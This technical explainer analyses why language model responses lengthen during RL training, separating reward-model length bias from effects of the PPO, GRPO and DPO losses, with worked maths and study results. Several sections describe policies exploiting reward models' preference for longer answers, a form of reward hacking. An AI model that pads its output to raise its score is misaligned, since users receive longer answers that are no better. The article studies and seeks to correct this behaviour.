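# Why responses grow longer in language model RL training: the reward or the optimizer

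## What does it mean for length growth to come from the reward or from the optimizer?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own output. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use RL after a model has learned to predict text, to make chat assistants more helpful and to improve models' mathematics and programming skills.

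Responses often get longer during this training. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL on openly available models, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average length of Qwen3-8B's chat answers doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

Length growth can come from the reward, if longer responses score higher, or from the training procedure. The update that a training program computes differs in several ways from the gradient of the expected reward, and some of those differences can lengthen responses even when longer responses don't score higher.

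### How a response gets its length

A language model produces text one token at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one of them. Generation stops when the model produces the end token, which is also in the vocabulary, or uses up its token budget (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). Cutting off a response at the budget is called truncation.

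In the language of RL the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $|y|$ for its length in tokens and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The probability of a whole response is then a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A response's length depends on the probability of the end token at each step, and small changes in that probability add up. If the probability were the same at every step, lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1% would double the average response from 500 tokens to 1,000. In real policies, the end token is very unlikely mid-sentence and likely after a finished answer. Training can therefore lengthen responses without directly changing the end token's probability at any given point. It can instead raise the probability of tokens that begin another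 paragraph or a second check of the result, which lead to points where the model is unlikely to stop.

### Rewards and the training objective

Rewards for language models come mainly from two sources. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response wins. The probability that response $y_w$ to prompt $x$ beats response $y_l$ is usually modeled as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Any feature that helps predict the winner can raise the score, even if it has little to do with quality.

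A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a test. Liu and colleagues use the simplest version, which is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a similar rule for mathematics, test cases for code, and an additional reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. For general requests, where no rule can check the answer, DeepSeek used reward models.

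The standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the current policy. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. A rule that checks answers does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from that text, so Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, as do many other reasoning projects.

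### The policy gradient

To raise the expected reward, a training program needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which it rises fastest. The difficulty is that the parameters affect the reward only through the choice of responses. A standard identity gets around this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over sampled responses. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the result is

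$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $A(x,y)=R(x,y)-b(x)$ is the advantage, and $b(x)$ is a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, because token probabilities sum to 1 and the baseline terms therefore average to zero. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely in its context, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

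The sum in this formula runs over all tokens and is not divided by the response's length. Some published versions do divide by length. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, include a factor of $1/|y|$ in the gradient for language models. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the same factor appears in the PPO loss because it is common practice in implementations, and that it is not part of the formal derivation.

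What does the exact gradient do to length? Each sampled response pushes in both directions at once. A successful response of 300 tokens makes the end token more likely at the point where it stopped, and makes continuing more likely at the 299 points where it went on. The net effect is easiest to see in an idealized policy that has a separate adjustable score $z$ for each token in each context. For the end token in context $s$,

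$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial z_{\mathrm{end}}(s)}=P(s)\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{stop}}(s)-Q_{\mathrm{go}}(s)\big)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that a response reaches this context, $p$ is the current probability of the end token there, and the two $Q$ terms are the expected rewards of stopping and of going on. Stopping becomes more likely exactly where it earns more than continuing does. The length of the response enters only if it affects the reward.

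### PPO and GRPO

Training programs do not follow this gradient exactly. They estimate it from a limited batch of responses, and they often take several update steps on the same batch, by which time the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) handles the mismatch with the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and old probability of each token. It maximizes a sum over tokens of

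$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow band around 1. Once a token with positive advantage has become more likely by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, its gradient drops to zero. The same happens once a token with negative advantage has become less likely by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. Every ratio is 1 on the first step after sampling, so clipping can only affect later steps.

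PPO usually gives each token its own advantage $A_t$ using a value network, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. The common estimator blends these predictions with the actual reward. Wang and colleagues explain that relying more on the predictions reduces noise but introduces bias when the predictions are wrong.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the value network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses and compares them with one another:

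$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets this advantage. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Subtracting the group mean changes only the speed of training, because Lambert shows that the result matches an unbiased estimator up to the constant factor $G/(G-1)$. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the gradient's direction, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. It is 0.5 when half the group succeeds and about 0.24 when 1 response in 16 does, so dividing by it roughly doubles the harder prompt's weight relative to the easier one's, compared with the plain gradient. The original GRPO loss also averages over tokens within each response before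 averaging over responses (sequence averaging), which introduces the factor of $1/|y|$.

### Reward-driven and optimizer-driven growth

Length growth is reward-driven if it would still occur when training followed the exact gradient of expected reward. It is optimizer-driven if it comes from anything else in the update, whether loss averaging, advantage estimation, clipping, the KL penalty or sampling.

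For a single small step the split can be written down. Let $\bar L(\theta)$ be the policy's average response length, $g$ the exact gradient of expected reward, $u$ the update direction that the program actually uses, and $\eta$ the step size. Then

$$\Delta\bar L\;\approx\;\eta\,\nabla\bar L\cdot g\;+\;\eta\,\nabla\bar L\cdot(u-g)$$

with the reward-driven part first and the optimizer-driven part after it. (This assumes that $u$ and $g$ are on the same scale.) Over a whole run the two parts do not simply add up, because a policy that has grown longer for one reason meets different rewards afterwards. The comparison is then with a counterfactual run, one with the same reward and an exact gradient, and experimenters can only approximate it.

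*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes length changes driven by the reward from a preference for length built into the loss function. Optimizer-driven growth is somewhat broader than the effect of that preference because it also includes the effects of the KL penalty and sampling.

One way the reward can make responses longer is by favoring length itself, so that padding an answer raises its score. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes the doubling in length of Qwen3-8B's answers as exploitation of the reward model's bias toward length. When the researchers rescaled the reward, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the starting length, while the score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This makes the extra thousand tokens look unnecessary, but it doesn't prove that the reward model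 caused all of them, because changing the reward to discourage length can also offset growth from the optimizer.

Alternatively, the reward may not depend directly on length, but longer answers may succeed more often. Suppose a policy answers a problem in either 100 or 400 tokens and chooses the long form with probability $q$. If the long form is correct 60% of the time and the short form 40%, the expected reward is $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, regardless of the token counts. Its slope in $q$ is 0.2, so following the exact gradient increases $q$. If both forms were correct half the time, the slope would be zero and the exact gradient would not change $q$. A steady rise in length in that case would have to come from the optimizer.

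The DeepSeek-Math-7B run in *SimpleRL-Zoo* loosely fits this second pattern. Its accuracy more than tripled while its responses lengthened, but the reward can raise accuracy while the loss causes much of the growth in length.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a case of length growth driven by the optimizer. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation made responses grow faster and stay longer, which the paper traces to updates with negative advantages.

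### Borderline cases

The KL penalty is part of the objective but not the reward, because it measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, regardless of how good the response is. Length changes caused by the penalty therefore count as optimizer-driven, even if training follows the exact gradient of the full objective. This classification should not depend on where the code applies the penalty. PPO implementations for RLHF commonly subtract it from the reward at each token before computing advantages, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

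Truncation affects length through the reward when it changes the score. A response cut off at the length limit often has no final answer, so a verifier gives it 0. In RLHF, scores on unfinished text can be erratic, and Lambert describes a common remedy, which is to run the reward model only on responses that reached the end token and penalize the rest. In both settings the reward depends on whether the response finished, so the resulting pressure to finish in time is reward-driven. If a program instead drops truncated responses from the batch, the sample changes but the reward does not, so any effect on length is optimizer-driven.

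Unlike the idealized policy above, a neural network also doesn't have a separate score for each context, so an update that makes continuing more likely on hard problems may do the same on easy ones, where continuing doesn't increase the reward. This extra length still counts as reward-driven, even if the added tokens are useless, because it results from applying the exact gradient to a real network.

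Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Length growth that comes from the form of this expression, rather than from the preferences in the data, counts as an effect of the training procedure.

### Why the distinction matters

The remedies differ. If the reward favors length as such, the natural repair is to the reward or to its training data. DeepSeek, for example, built the preference pairs for its helpfulness reward model so that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset. Another option is an explicit length penalty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) restates one by Arora and Zanette, which applies only to correct answers:

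$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ is correct}\}\cdot\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y|-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of correct responses to the same prompt, so responses to a hard problem are not penalized heavily for the long reasoning it needs. With $\alpha=0.2$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, one a standard deviation longer gets about 0.85, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

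If the growth comes from the optimizer, the reward may not need to change, and the fix belongs in the loss or the advantage estimate. A length penalty would also shorten responses, but it would offset one distortion with another, and its correct strength would change with the training setup. If the reward model instead scores long answers too highly, correcting the loss will not stop the model from producing them, because the corrected loss makes training follow the reward more closely.

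The distinction also affects what we can infer about a model's abilities from length growth. *DeepSeek-R1* uses the phrase "thinking time" to describe the growing length of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained by RL without first fine-tuning it on example answers. Liu and colleagues, who studied this kind of training, note that people often take such growth as a sign that a model is developing skills like self-reflection, and argue that the GRPO loss may account for part of the growth.

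Longer responses do not by themselves bring better reasoning. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded instruction-tuned vision-language models directly for longer responses. The responses grew substantially, but benchmark accuracy stayed roughly flat. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, most models hit the length limit in fewer than 5% of responses, but Mistral-7B-v0.1 hit it often. The paper uses this model to illustrate how unstable training can inflate length with repeated text.

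## How much of the growth in chat models comes from the reward model?

Early papers on RLHF reported that it lengthens a chat model's answers, and mostly dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) were the first to look for the source by intervening on each stage of training, from the preference data to the PPO update. They concluded that the growth came mainly from the reward model. Their models are several generations old, so only newer experiments can show whether the conclusion still holds.

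They started from Llama-7B models that had already gone through fine-tuning on example answers, and trained them with the PPO code in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Each run used one of three sets of preference pairs:

- WebGPT: 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack: 100,000 pairs of answers from technical Stack Exchange forums, where upvotes decide the winner.
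- RLCD: 40,000 pairs of synthetic dialogue replies, where the losing reply comes from a prompt that asks for unhelpful output.

Average length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Length limits affect two of these figures. Test answers stopped at about 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer must have reached the limit, and the true growth there could be much larger. On WebGPT, the training limit was only 156 tokens, so the policy got no direct feedback on stopping after that point. Some of the rise to 230 probably reflects the looser limit at test time.

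### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Reward rose along with length in all three settings. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. They call the weighted average of these differences the non-length reward gain:

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\Big(\bar R_b^{\,\mathrm{after}}-\bar R_b^{\,\mathrm{before}}\Big)$$

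Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$ from both models, and $N$ is the total. Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1, and PPO raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the average within each bucket stays the same, so the non-length gain is zero.

The non-length gain was 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers started close to the length limit. The measure is weaker on WebGPT and Stack because PPO changed answer lengths so much that few buckets held many answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together. The share was still low on WebGPT (15%) and RLCD (19%), and it was 57% on Stack.

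This explains where the reward came from, but not why the answers got longer. If a flaw in the PPO loss had pushed answers from 100 tokens to 230, and the reward model happened to score longer answers higher, reward would have risen through length alone. The non-length share would have been close to zero in that case too.

### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

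$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

The score is highest at a target length $L$, which they set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. They then had simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compare the trained policies with the starting model. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of its comparisons and the policy trained with the real reward model won 58%. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%, and on Stack 59% and 58%.

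Any preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't fully explain the length-only policy's win rates. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding and leads the policy to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

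The win rates are mainly a warning about reward models and evaluations, and the lengths are more useful for finding the cause of the growth. On WebGPT, training the same starting model with the same algorithm led to 118-token answers under the length-only reward and 230-token answers under the learned reward model. The 112-token difference must come from the reward, although the reward's size matters here as well as its shape. A 100-token answer already scores 0.64 under the length-only formula, so longer answers could add little reward relative to the KL penalty.

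### Changing PPO, then changing the reward model

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: tripling the KL penalty, adding a length penalty to the reward, rescaling the reward by its running mean and standard deviation, and replacing overlong answers in the batch with other samples. On WebGPT, the three versions that trained successfully ended at 120 to 128 tokens, compared with 230 for standard PPO, which removes roughly four fifths of the growth. On RLCD, the results ranged from 72 to 97 tokens, compared with 94. On Stack, they were 249 and 250 tokens, but the length limit makes these results mostly uninformative.

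Every successful run still ended with longer answers than the starting model's and earned less reward than standard PPO. Training failed on WebGPT and Stack with the length penalty, and on Stack and RLCD when long answers were replaced. Where Singhal and colleagues checked, length still accounted for most of the reward gain. They took this as a sign that the problem arose before PPO.

They then retrained the reward models in three ways. Balancing removes preference pairs until, for every size of length difference, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. Random pairing adds examples in which an answer to the question is preferred over an answer to a different question. Confidence filtering drops about half of the training pairs, keeping those for which an earlier reward model's predictions were uncertain. The table gives each reward model's correlation between length and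 score across eight answers to the same prompt, followed by the average length after PPO.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Standard | 0.72; 230 tokens | 0.55; 257 tokens | 0.67; 94 tokens |
| Balanced data | −0.13; no result | −0.09; 148 tokens | 0.62; 82 tokens |
| Random pairing | 0.35; 139 tokens | 0.37; 256 tokens | 0.43; 112 tokens |
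| Confidence filtering | 0.67; 141 tokens | 0.31; 244 tokens | 0.57; 97 tokens |

The balanced run on Stack is the study's best evidence that the reward model drives growth. Standard PPO had pushed answers to the length limit, but the same procedure cut them to 148 tokens, well below the starting length, when the correlation between reward and length was near zero. The simulated annotators preferred these shorter answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time.

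The other results in the table are less consistent. On WebGPT, confidence filtering barely changed the correlation but removed two thirds of the growth. On RLCD, random pairing lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the answers came out longer than before. Balancing also left the WebGPT reward model only 52.6% accurate on held-out pairs, little better than guessing.

Reward models learn to favor length even though the preference data are only mildly imbalanced. The longer answer wins 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD, and WebGPT, with the smallest imbalance, produced the strongest correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and found that the reward models stayed close to undecided on most of them. The models' confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, as did most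 of their confident mistakes. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to length being an easy pattern in data that are otherwise hard to learn from, so a small number of easy examples can dominate the result. This would also explain why balancing did so little on RLCD.

### What the study leaves open about the optimizer

None of the four changes to PPO altered how the loss averages over tokens, the advantage estimates or the clipping. Two of them, the length penalty and the rescaling, actually change the reward. Responses still grew longer under every change, but that doesn't rule out the optimizer as a cause, because the experiments didn't vary the parts of it most likely to cause growth.

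Loss averaging matters most here, because Liu and colleagues list TRL's PPO loss among those that divide by response length. But Singhal and colleagues cite the TRL repository without a version number, and the library has changed, so it is uncertain how their runs averaged the loss. It is reasonable to suspect the loss, because *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a PPO run in which answers grew even though every answer received the same reward of −0.5.

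The optimizer, however, was the same in the standard and balanced runs on Stack, so it can't account for the difference between 257 tokens and 148. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often a good answer. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. If the PPO loss had a lengthening effect of its own, this mild negative correlation was enough to cancel it. These runs can't rule out that the loss amplified growth that the reward started.

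### Training against debiased reward models

If the reward model causes the growth, a reward model without length bias should stop it. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tested this by training two networks together as one reward model, one with 7 billion parameters and a much smaller one that received noisy input. The noise hides most of the meaning, so the small network learns mainly crude cues such as length, leaving less of that pattern for the large network to learn. They then ran PPO with the large network alone.

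The paper reports average lengths on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, but doesn't give the unit. The unit is probably characters, because training capped answers at 512 tokens and one average is 689.

| Starting policy | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Debiased reward model | Growth remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 41% |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 49% |
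| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 45% |

On a second set of prompts, between 30% and 45% of the growth remained. The debiased reward model removed somewhat more than half of the growth in every case. When Shen and colleagues trained the Alpaca policy against the small network alone, its answers reached a length of 684, almost exactly as long as with the ordinary reward model.

The remaining growth should not be credited to the optimizer, because the debiased reward models still gave longer answers higher scores. Their correlations with length were only 16% to 24% lower than those of the ordinary models. Correlation is also a poor guide to growth. Of the three ordinary reward models, BLOOMZ's had the highest correlation (0.39), but its policy's answers hardly grew, while Alpaca's had the lowest (0.18) and its policy's answers grew the most. Correlation measures how reliably score rises with length,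 not how many points an extra sentence adds. How much a policy's answers grow depends on those points, the KL penalty and how readily the starting model writes longer text.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added a term to reward-model training that penalizes any information about which answer is longer. After PPO with this reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave answers of 679 tokens on the chat benchmark ArenaHard, against 722 with an earlier debiasing method and 754 for what the paper calls the original baseline, apparently a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Total length was 10% below that baseline, but without the length before PPO, this result also can't be turned into a share of the growth. The treatment was modest, lowering the correlation between length and score only from 0.533 to 0.468.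 The ordinary reward model had acquired its bias toward longer answers even though the preferred examples in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, much as the RLCD reward model kept its bias after balancing.

Many papers on debiasing reward models stop before RL training. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a small network to fit the relation between length and score. They found that scores climb steeply among short answers, flatten out among longer ones and sometimes dip among the longest. They tested their corrected reward model with DPO and by using it to pick the best of eight answers, but left out PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings.

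A length correction that works on a fixed set of answers may not work in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in answers pooled from all prompts. But correlations remained among answers to the same prompt. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models all scored longer answers lower after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, all five scored longer answers higher. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, because the baseline removes differences between prompts, so a reward model that passes the pooled test can still push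 length up or down.

### Varying the bias in steps

The cleanest test so far comes from mathematics rather than chat. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a value network that had learned to predict whether a solution would be correct, and used its prediction as the only reward for further PPO training. This reward was biased against length, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome.

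Four runs subtracted different amounts of an estimated length bias from the score. The strength of the correction is described by how much it varies within a group of eight answers, compared with the score gap between correct and incorrect answers.

| Strength of the correction | Change in response length |
|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% |
| 16% | −4.2% |
| 34% | +12.8% |
| 56% | +33.6% |

The runs shared a starting policy and PPO settings and used no KL penalty, so the changes in length come from the changes in the reward. When the reward was whether the answer was correct, training responses stayed about the same length under the same settings, so PPO by itself did little to lengthen answers in this setup. The correction in the last row overshot, because subtracting the whole estimated bias against length left a reward that the policy could raise by writing more.

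There were only four runs, and a reward for solving mathematics problems differs from one for chat. But the runs varied how strongly the reward depended on length without changing the optimizer, which the chat studies mostly did not do.

### The same reward model, very different growth

Recent chat experiments suggest that the reward model alone doesn't explain the growth. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and answers grew only 6%, from 192 tokens to 204, averaged over four random seeds. The run in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers also used GRPO and the same reward model.

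Responses from the smaller Qwen3-4B grew similarly in that paper, from 1,139 tokens to 2,374 on Arena-Hard-Auto. On AlpacaEval, they grew from 737 tokens to 1,993 while the model's score fell from 40.1 to 33.9, so the extra text did not improve the answers. Multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to other answers to the same prompt reduced the Arena-Hard-Auto length to 1,377 tokens, still a fifth above the start. The paper's formula for the GRPO loss sums over the tokens of each response without dividing by its length. If the code follows the formula, length normalization did not cause the doubling.

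That makes the reward the more likely cause, but a simple bias toward long answers in Skywork-Reward-V2 doesn't fit well either. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the developers of recent reward models, including this one, curated their preference data for length, and that some of the strongest models now score long answers too low even when they are correct. The two projects also used different prompts and starting models, and the Qwen3 runs subtracted the score of a reference answer from the reward, then passed the result through a logistic function. Any of these differences could change how much an extra paragraph adds to the reward. Scoring Qwen3-8B's own short and long answers to the same prompts, at several points in training, would show directly whether the reward model favored longer answers.

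## Why does DPO lengthen answers without a separate reward model?

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy's answers get longer even though no reward model scores them and the policy doesn't write any during training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets of human preferences. Its answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data.

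Researchers disagree about why DPO lengthens answers. Some point to preference data in which the preferred answer is usually the longer one. Park and colleagues stress that the policy drifts to lengths the data don't cover. Others argue that DPO's loss itself depends on length.

### DPO's loss

DPO starts from the KL-penalized RLHF objective. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes this objective is

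$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The standard preference model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the preference pairs:

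$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and $\Delta$ is the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the implicit reward is a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

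The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy initially equals the reference model, and shrinks as the margin $\Delta$ grows.

### How length enters the loss

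Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each response's tokens by an average of 0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A 100-token response then has an implicit reward of 0.2, and a 400-token response has 0.8. The margin is 0.6 if the longer response is preferred and −0.6 if the shorter one is, even though both gained the same amount per token.

The effect on the gradient depends on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed. The table gives the margin and the weight for a pair with these lengths.

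| Average log-ratio per token (preferred, rejected) | Long response preferred | Short response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02, +0.02 | margin 0.6, weight 0.35 | margin −0.6, weight 0.65 |
| +0.02, −0.02 | margin 1.0, weight 0.27 | margin 1.0, weight 0.27 |
| +0.01, −0.03 | margin 0.7, weight 0.33 | margin 1.3, weight 0.21 |

In the first row, the pair with the short preferred response gets more weight, which works against length growth. In the last row, the rejected response has fallen faster than the preferred one has risen, and the pair with the long preferred response gets more weight. In general, the margin with the long response preferred exceeds the margin with the short one preferred by

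$$\beta\,(T_{\mathrm{long}}-T_{\mathrm{short}})\,(a_w+a_l)$$

where $T$ is length and $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. When their sum is negative, DPO learns more from pairs that favor the longer response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference learning, describes DPO as lowering rejected responses faster than it raises preferred ones, which is the situation in the last row.

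The number of tokens also matters because DPO sums log-probabilities over each response. If a 400-token response is preferred to a 100-token one, the update raises the probability of the 400 tokens and lowers that of the 100. If the shorter one is preferred, it does the reverse. All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so these updates roughly cancel if length is unrelated to preference. Any bias from the sum has to develop later, as the pairs' weights diverge.

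DPO's implicit reward can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt, so summing log-ratios over tokens doesn't in principle favor longer answers. If the true reward doesn't depend on length, the ideal policy has smaller average log-ratios on longer responses, which keeps the totals equal. Any algorithmic bias must therefore come from how training approaches that policy, or from its failure to reach it with limited data.

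### Preference data that favor longer answers

The simplest explanation, given in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, is that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity when preferred responses are systematically longer. In the datasets that Park and colleagues used, preferred responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones, by an average of 5% in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data and 8% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. A policy that merely reproduced the preferred responses would not double the length of its answers.

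A small average difference in length can still teach a policy to write more, because DPO raises the likelihood of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, rather than imitating the preferred answers, and sets no target length. The loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that penalty limits the change. Park and colleagues found that answers grew longer as they lowered $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05.

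Changing the labels while keeping the loss the same is a more direct test. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways of labeling responses for DPO. One labeled the larger model's response as better, and the other used GPT-4o as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. The paper attributes this to the known bias of language-model judges toward long responses. The labels must have caused the difference, whether through length itself or through content that takes more words.

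### Answers longer than those in the data

Park and colleagues link the growth to "out-of-distribution bootstrapping." DPO fits the implicit reward to responses in the dataset, but the resulting policy can write responses unlike any of them. If the fit contains a slight preference for length, the data can't correct it at lengths they don't cover. In RLHF, a policy can similarly exploit a reward model by writing answers unlike those used to train the reward model. DPO has only the implicit reward, which is part of the policy.

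To test this, they regressed the implicit reward on answer length. Length explained little or none of the variance on dataset responses, but 30% to 46% on answers sampled from the trained policy. The policy's answers were also far longer than most in the dataset, as expected if the explanation is right.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would appear to some extent in almost any trained policy. When a policy samples its next token, the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the reference model's, which is never negative. If training has shifted probabilities throughout an answer, the implicit reward tends to rise with each token the policy generates. This doesn't apply to dataset responses, which come from other sources. A policy whose answers hadn't grown longer could therefore show the same contrast between its own answers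 and the dataset's.

The runs with a length penalty support this reading. Lamparth and colleagues point out that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance on the policy's own answers in 11 of the 12 penalized settings from Park and colleagues, even though those answers were shorter. So the correlation can persist after most of the growth is gone.

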